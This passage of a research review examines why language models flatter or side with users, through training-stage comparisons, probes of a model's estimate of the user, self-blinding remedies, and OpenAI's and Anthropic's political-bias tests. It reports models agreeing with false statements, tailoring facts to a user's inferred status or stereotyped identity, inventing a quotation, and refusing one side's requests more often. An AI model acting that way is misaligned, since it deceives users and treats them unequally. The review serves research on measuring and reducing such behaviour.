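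Later work has weakened the idea that raters simply like flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* compared how often raters chose the more agreeable answer with how often they chose the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data and by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models. It led by only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to capture diverse values. In many cases the user's claim was valid, so agreeing was appropriate.

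The exceptions depended on who was rating. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the study's LLM judge considered invalid, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Developers who train on different ratings could therefore produce assistants that differ considerably in how readily they agree with users.

Preference training can also encourage agreement when a language model does the rating. In the same study, researchers trained a small Llama model with an LLM judge whose instructions emphasised qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. The Llama model's rate of inappropriate agreement ended 2.95 points higher than when the instructions downplayed those qualities. The researchers had chosen qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. In a separate test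 of 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Information supplied with the question may therefore matter more than a moderate change to the reward, although the two tests used different models.

### Comparisons of training stages

The most direct way to separate the causes is to test a model before and after each stage of training. In 2022, Perez and colleagues introduced a test in which a user gives a short biography that includes their views, then asks which of two answers the model prefers. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Perez and colleagues found that agreement with the user increased with model size, up to 52 billion parameters, and that RLHF did not reduce it and sometimes increased it.

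Wei and colleagues gave Google's PaLM models the same test, which covers politics, philosophy and language research. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by another 10% in the 540-billion one. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, made the smallest model repeat the user's opinion 26% more often. Neither the increase in size nor the instruction tuning involved human preference ratings.

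"Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models" suggests that the examples used for instruction tuning may not teach a model to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions. The tuned models even agreed with false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when a user introduced as a mathematics professor endorsed them. All but the smallest model had rejected almost all such sums when the user gave no opinion, so an inability to do the arithmetic can't explain the change. Larger models may have agreed more because they were better at working out which option matched the user's view. However, Soares and colleagues found no such effect of model size.

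*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of three small models that their developers had released after each main stage of training. The table shows how often the models sided with the political position in the user's biography. A model that took the two sides equally often would score 50%.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
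|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 69.8% | 92.3% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 62.8% | 70.1% | 75.2% | 93.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 66.6% | 86.9% | 90.8% | 93.1% |

All three base models agreed with users more than half the time, as the pretraining explanation predicts. Preference training then changed agreement by −1.3, +5.1 and +3.9 percentage points. SmolLM3 had reached 96.8% agreement before supervised fine-tuning, after an intermediate stage of training on reasoning examples.

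OLMo 3's largest increase, 17.8 points, came after preference training, in the final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This stage normally rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. It isn't obvious why that would make a model agree with a user's politics, and neither raters' preferences nor pretraining explains the increase well.

The researchers also tested whether the models resisted pushback on factual questions and whether they flattered users when giving personal advice. Across the three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The researchers conclude that the behaviour mostly develops during pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that the developers who choose the training examples bear more responsibility for it than raters do.

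That conclusion may understate the role of preference training. Frontier models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizable share of the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning. Raters' preferences could therefore have influenced the small models indirectly, through those answers. The largest commercial models may also develop differently, but outsiders cannot test their intermediate versions.

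Yang and colleagues looked for the source of the behaviour in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing and measured how strongly each training example produced it. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from supervised fine-tuning, which used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. But one of those datasets consists of mathematics problems about invented people, and the pattern may partly reflect named characters or cheerful language. These rankings are therefore weaker evidence than the comparison of stages. In all three model families, the answers that raters chose also scored higher than those they rejected, so the preference data pushed somewhat toward agreement.

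The biographies state a position, so these results apply to stated opinions and may not apply to group labels alone. Fu and colleagues found that a model's susceptibility to a user's opinions does not necessarily predict its susceptibility to the user's group, so a general habit of agreeing may not explain both. Researchers could ask the same successive versions one question twice, once as "a conservative" and once as "a liberal", without expressing an opinion. A difference between the base model's two answers would point to pretraining. A difference that first appeared after supervised fine-tuning would point to the example answers, and one that first appeared after preference training would point to the raters.

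### The model's picture of the user

Törnberg and Schimmel asked models which answer the requester wanted to hear, but caution that such reports can differ from the computation that produces an answer. Researchers can look for the model's estimate of the user more directly with a linear probe. As a model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, x. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, for example that the user is a woman:

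p = σ(w · x)

The researchers find the weights, w, by training the probe on conversations with users whose gender is known. If the probe then works on new conversations, information about the user's gender must be present in the model's internal activity, but that doesn't prove the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add a multiple of a chosen direction, v, to the numbers, turning x into x + Nv, and see whether the answer changes.

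In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) read and changed the internal estimate of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, now an old model. They had language models write conversations with users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic statuses. The best probes identified these traits with 94% to 98% accuracy. Changing the internal estimate also changed the answers. For each trait, the researchers asked 30 questions with the estimate set to contrasting users, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users in 93% to 100% of cases.

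The changes could be harmful. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that no direct flights were available. Such an estimate can alter the facts in an answer without favouring the user. It would explain side-taking only if training had also taught the model that people should get answers that suit their group.

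The invented conversations often revealed a user's traits through stereotypes, so they could not show how much stereotypes contributed to the estimate. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated stated traits from stereotypes by using 14,000 conversations built from templates. Some users stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and others did not. They then discussed neutral or stereotypical foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits with one of three small models.

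Stereotypes strongly affected how the models represented users who had not stated their identity. After conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The models rarely revealed these guesses when asked directly, naming the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers to questions such as "What is my race?" Yet when a user asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Asking an assistant is therefore not a reliable way to learn what it assumes about a user.

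Stating an identity did not always correct the model's estimate of it. When users gave their gender and then discussed hobbies stereotypical of another gender, the probe indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of Llama's conversations. Something similar could happen to a liberal who mentions supporting the Dallas Cowboys, because GPT-3.5 treated Cowboys fans like conservatives. Neplenbroek and colleagues could usually restore the stated identity by altering the model's internal activity. Moving the estimate toward "no information" was less successful, and answers to indirect questions often mentioned the stereotyped group even more.

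Neither of these experiments looked for the user's politics. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used a probe to look for partisanship inside Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given one tweet from each party, the probe would rate the Republican's as more Republican about 94.5% of the time. Pushing the model's activity along the direction the probe used changed what the model wrote. It completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage when pushed left, and when pushed right it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and invented a quotation from a Republican congressman. The pushing did not always work as intended, since the model argued against repealing Obamacare when pushed right.

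Tam's experiment did not involve users, although Tam presents partisan bias as part of how models represent them. The probe learned how politicians write, and the intervention changed which side the model wrote from. A model could represent Republican writing this way without representing whether the user is a Republican. To connect the two, researchers would need to train a probe on conversations with partisan users, then change the model's estimate of the user's party while keeping the question the same. If the answer moved toward the new party, the estimate would be a cause of side-taking.

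## Countermeasures and developers' own tests

Hiding from a model which side the user is on prevents more favouritism than telling the model to ignore that information. But the main evidence comes from personal quarrels, and researchers have tested few remedies on requesters from rival groups. Developers also test their models for political bias, but their published tests compare requests that express opposing viewpoints rather than the same request from people on opposing sides.

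### Self-blinding

Someone who knows which of two quarrelling neighbours is a friend can't judge the quarrel as if they didn't know. A language model can get around this problem, because a fresh copy of it can answer without the information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, call this self-blinding. It has four steps:

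1. The model receives the full question, including who the user is.
2. It rewrites the question without the details that could bias the answer.
3. It sends the new version to a copy of itself that can't see the conversation.
4. It reads the copy's answer and then replies to the user.

They tried the method on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with 60 invented disputes over matters such as dirty dishes, overhanging trees and inheritances. Each prompt contained both parties' accounts in full, and the model had to answer "You" or "Them". Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed between versions of a dispute. The evidence was therefore the same whoever was asking, unlike in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied.

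The researchers measured favouritism on a logarithmic scale:

support for A = ln(probability of siding with A / probability of siding with B)

favouritism = support for A when A is the user − support for A when B is the user

A model whose answers didn't depend on who was asking would score zero. GPT-4.1 averaged 9.34 and Qwen averaged 16.10. A difference of 9.34 is enough to raise the probability of siding with A from about 1% to about 99%.

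Instructions were a poor remedy. When the user told GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was asking, or to answer as if it didn't know, its favouritism score fell but remained between 2.5 and 6.6. When the user told it not to be sycophantic, the score fell to −5.94, meaning it favoured the other party. Qwen's score stayed above 11 with every instruction.

For self-blinding, the researchers gave a copy of each model the same question with the labels replaced by random letters, such as "Person D's side", then showed the model its copy's verdict. GPT-4.1 adopted that verdict 79% of the time, and both models showed much less favouritism than under any instruction alone. Some favouritism remained because the models were more likely to accept a verdict that suited the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that did and 76% of the others.

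Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had an unbiased answer available and overruled it. "Knowingly" may be too strong, because the words "my side" were still in the model's context when it made its final choice and could have influenced it as before. A developer could avoid the problem by giving the user the copy's answer directly. Christian and Mazor suggest a similar method, in which the model removes the biasing details from the conversation and continues from the edited version.

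#### Why ignoring information is hard

A second experiment, on 65 yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, shows how instructions can fail. The researchers varied the race and gender of the person the decision was about and compared each answer with the one the model gave when the prompt mentioned neither. For GPT-4.1, the two answers differed by an average of 3.85 on the same kind of logarithmic scale. Telling the model to ignore race and gender increased the difference to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without that information increased it to 9.24.

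These instructions somewhat reduced the average differences between groups. But the model had to estimate the correction, and it often overcorrected. For one scholarship, GPT-4.1 initially favoured men, but when asked to imagine not knowing the applicant's gender, it favoured women by a larger margin. Access to the blinded copy's answer removed the significant differences between groups and brought individual answers closer to the blinded ones.

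#### What the method can't hide

The researchers wrote the blinded prompts themselves, so the results show what happens when the redaction is done well. The models were less reliable when they had to do the redaction. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy of itself in only 24% of cases, and a third of its requests to the copy still revealed the person's gender through a pronoun. In the disputes, the models often left out information the copy needed.

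A requester's allegiance would be harder to remove than a label, because a football supporter's "we", a phrase such as "the Kiev regime" or the language of the question could reveal it. Self-blinding also does not correct the baseline lean, since a copy that favours one party will favour it whoever is asking. Each extra call to the model adds cost and delay.

Christian and Mazor acknowledge that some answers should take identity into account. Suppose a Ukrainian refugee asks whether a Russian strike on a power station was lawful, and whether she can claim compensation for her home. Her nationality may determine whether she can claim compensation, but it has no bearing on whether the strike was lawful. An assistant could send only the question about the strike to a blinded copy, but it would have to recognise which question depends on her nationality, and nobody appears to have tested how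 well models do that.

### Training, instructions and memory

Researchers have tested other remedies on such different cues that their results can't be ranked.

| Countermeasure | What the test varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on synthetic examples | The user's stated opinion | Less agreement with the user |
| Fixed political persona for the model | The user's profile and opinion | Different baseline lean, almost no change in responsiveness |
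| Answering "as a UN peacekeeper" | The language of the question | GPT-4's bias on disputed territory fell from 22% to 10% |
| Changing the model's internal estimate of the user | Age, gender, race and socioeconomic status | Usually restored a stated identity, less good at erasing a guess |
| Switching memory off | Stored information about real partisans | Removed a shift of about 0.08 points on a scale from −3 to +3 |

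Wei, Huang and colleagues found that instruction tuning made PaLM models more sycophantic, and proposed training on synthetic examples to reduce sycophancy. They generated simple claims known to be true or false and attributed opinions about them to invented users. Because the users' opinions were unrelated to the truth, a model could not learn to answer correctly by agreeing with them. A short round of training on these examples reduced sycophancy on other questions.

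Developers could adapt this to groups by writing the same question as if it came from a Republican, a Democrat and a user who states no party, then training the model to give all three the same answer. That is easy when the question asks for an unemployment figure, but for a question about abortion, someone would have to decide what the shared answer should be. The examples would also need to include requests in which identity matters, or the model might learn to ignore a Muslim user's faith when planning a Ramadan meal.

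Developers can change the instructions in a system prompt without retraining the model. Anthropic uses Claude's system prompt to tell it to use neutral terms and avoid unsolicited political opinions, according to the company's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company reports that the prompt can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to use it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a related experiment by Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which users saw less slant in the answers and trusted them more when many models were prompted to be neutral. Both findings concern how a model treats political views in general. A prompt could make an assistant sound more neutral to everyone without closing the gap between what Democrats and Republicans receive.

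Changing the model's internal estimate of the user requires access to its internal activity, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Switching memory off needs no technical skill and is the only one of these measures researchers have tested in the accounts of real partisans. But it discards everything useful the assistant has stored, and it makes no difference when users mention their party in the question.

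### OpenAI's test of slanted questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets the standard that a question's political slant should not affect how objective the answer is, which comes close to ruling out side-taking. ChatGPT may match the user's tone, but the arguments, facts and range of views in its answer should not favour a side. Users can still ask for a one-sided explanation, because OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default but under the user's control.

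The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version for each side. On immigration, the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control". The charged liberal version refers to "racist border militarization". GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five kinds of bias:

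- **User escalation:** amplifying the political stance in the prompt
- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one perspective when the user did not ask for a one-sided answer
- **Political refusals:** declining to answer without a good reason

A reply that sides with the user should score badly on escalation, and one that sides against the user should score badly on invalidation. OpenAI found that escalation, personal opinions and asymmetric coverage were the three most common kinds of bias, while invalidation was rare. So when the models' tone was biased, it usually favoured the user. Bias was low on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect.

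The overall scores were low. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even the example answers written to illustrate the standard scored above zero. All these figures predate the GPT-6 models.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. A week's sample of conversations in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) suggests that politics, public policy or social issues come up in about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude. If a similar share of ChatGPT's responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones, which is still a small share.

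The five versions of a prompt are also different questions. On immigration, the mildly conservative version is about the costs of an open border, and the mildly liberal one is about why conservatives oppose immigrants from the south. Good answers to these should differ, so comparing them would not show whether the model had adapted to the user. OpenAI's grader instead scores each reply against a set of rules. This can catch a plainly one-sided answer, but it could easily miss a slight shift in emphasis like the one in the Princeton audit, where the judges saw the answers to one question together.

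### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic tests for "even-handedness", which means engaging with opposing political views equally well. The test uses pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from two sides, such as an argument for the Republican approach to healthcare and one for the Democratic approach. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence.

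A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the original test, reads both replies. A pair fails on even-handedness if, for example, one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points. The grader also records whether the replies mention opposing views and whether the model refused. The table shows the results from November 2025.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
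| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison was not entirely equal because the Claude models had their system prompt and GPT-5 and Gemini had none. The choice of grader mattered less. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs both graded, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

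Scores for newer Claude models are close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

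In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error given for that result. The site ran its own 36 pairs on Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a judge model from another company passed 34 to 36 of them. That is too few pairs to check a score of 99%, because a model that failed 8% of the time would still pass all 36 about once in 20 attempts.

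Anthropic's standard mostly concerns viewpoints rather than who is asking. Claude should make the best case for most views on request, represent several perspectives where people disagree, and avoid unsolicited persuasion. One trait Anthropic has used in training does bear on side-taking, because it has Claude answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". An assistant that sounded conservative to conservatives and liberal to liberals would violate this in both conversations, even though its answers would look balanced on average.

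### How a model could pass and still take sides

Suppose users ask an assistant for an essay on whether tariffs help American workers. The scores below are invented and show how strong each essay is, from 0 to 10.

| Requester | Essay in favour of tariffs | Essay against tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Party not given | 8 | 8 |
| Republican | 9 | 5 |
| Democrat | 5 | 9 |

A paired-prompt test would compare the two essays for the unidentified requester and rate them equally good. It would also rate them equal if a Republican asked for the essay in favour and a Democrat asked for the one against, because both would score 9. The assistant's favouritism appears only when different requesters make the same request. A Republican who wants the case against tariffs, perhaps to prepare for a debate, gets a much weaker essay than a Democrat does.

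GPT-3.5 behaved much like this in Li, Chen and Saphra's experiment on refusals. It refused conservatives and liberals about equally often when they asked for arguments for their own side, but it refused both groups far more often when they asked for the other side's arguments.

A more recent comparison involves Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the models with a reported even-handedness score of 99%. In POLI-SHIFT, its ratings still differed between liberal and conservative users, though it refused so often that the size of the gap is uncertain. The two results are compatible because a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still change its own rating to suit the user.

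Developers could vary the requester's group in the tests they already have. Sending both prompts in each of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs as a Republican, a Democrat and an unidentified user would take 8,100 replies instead of 2,700. The test would also need more questions that ask for information or a verdict. In Anthropic's sample, only about 0.01% of US conversations asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and people more often asked things like where a candidate stood on an issue. An assistant could take sides on such a question by choosing which of the candidate's votes to mention.

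The scoring would have to pick up such differences. Abboud and colleagues argue that the developers' tests often miss them, as when a model cites a specific law against one country but mentions only vague "legal concerns" about another. Fu and colleagues have already used finer scoring while varying the requester. Their judges checked for one-sided structure and selective evidence in answers about the same news event for users with different political profiles. They based these checks partly on OpenAI's categories.
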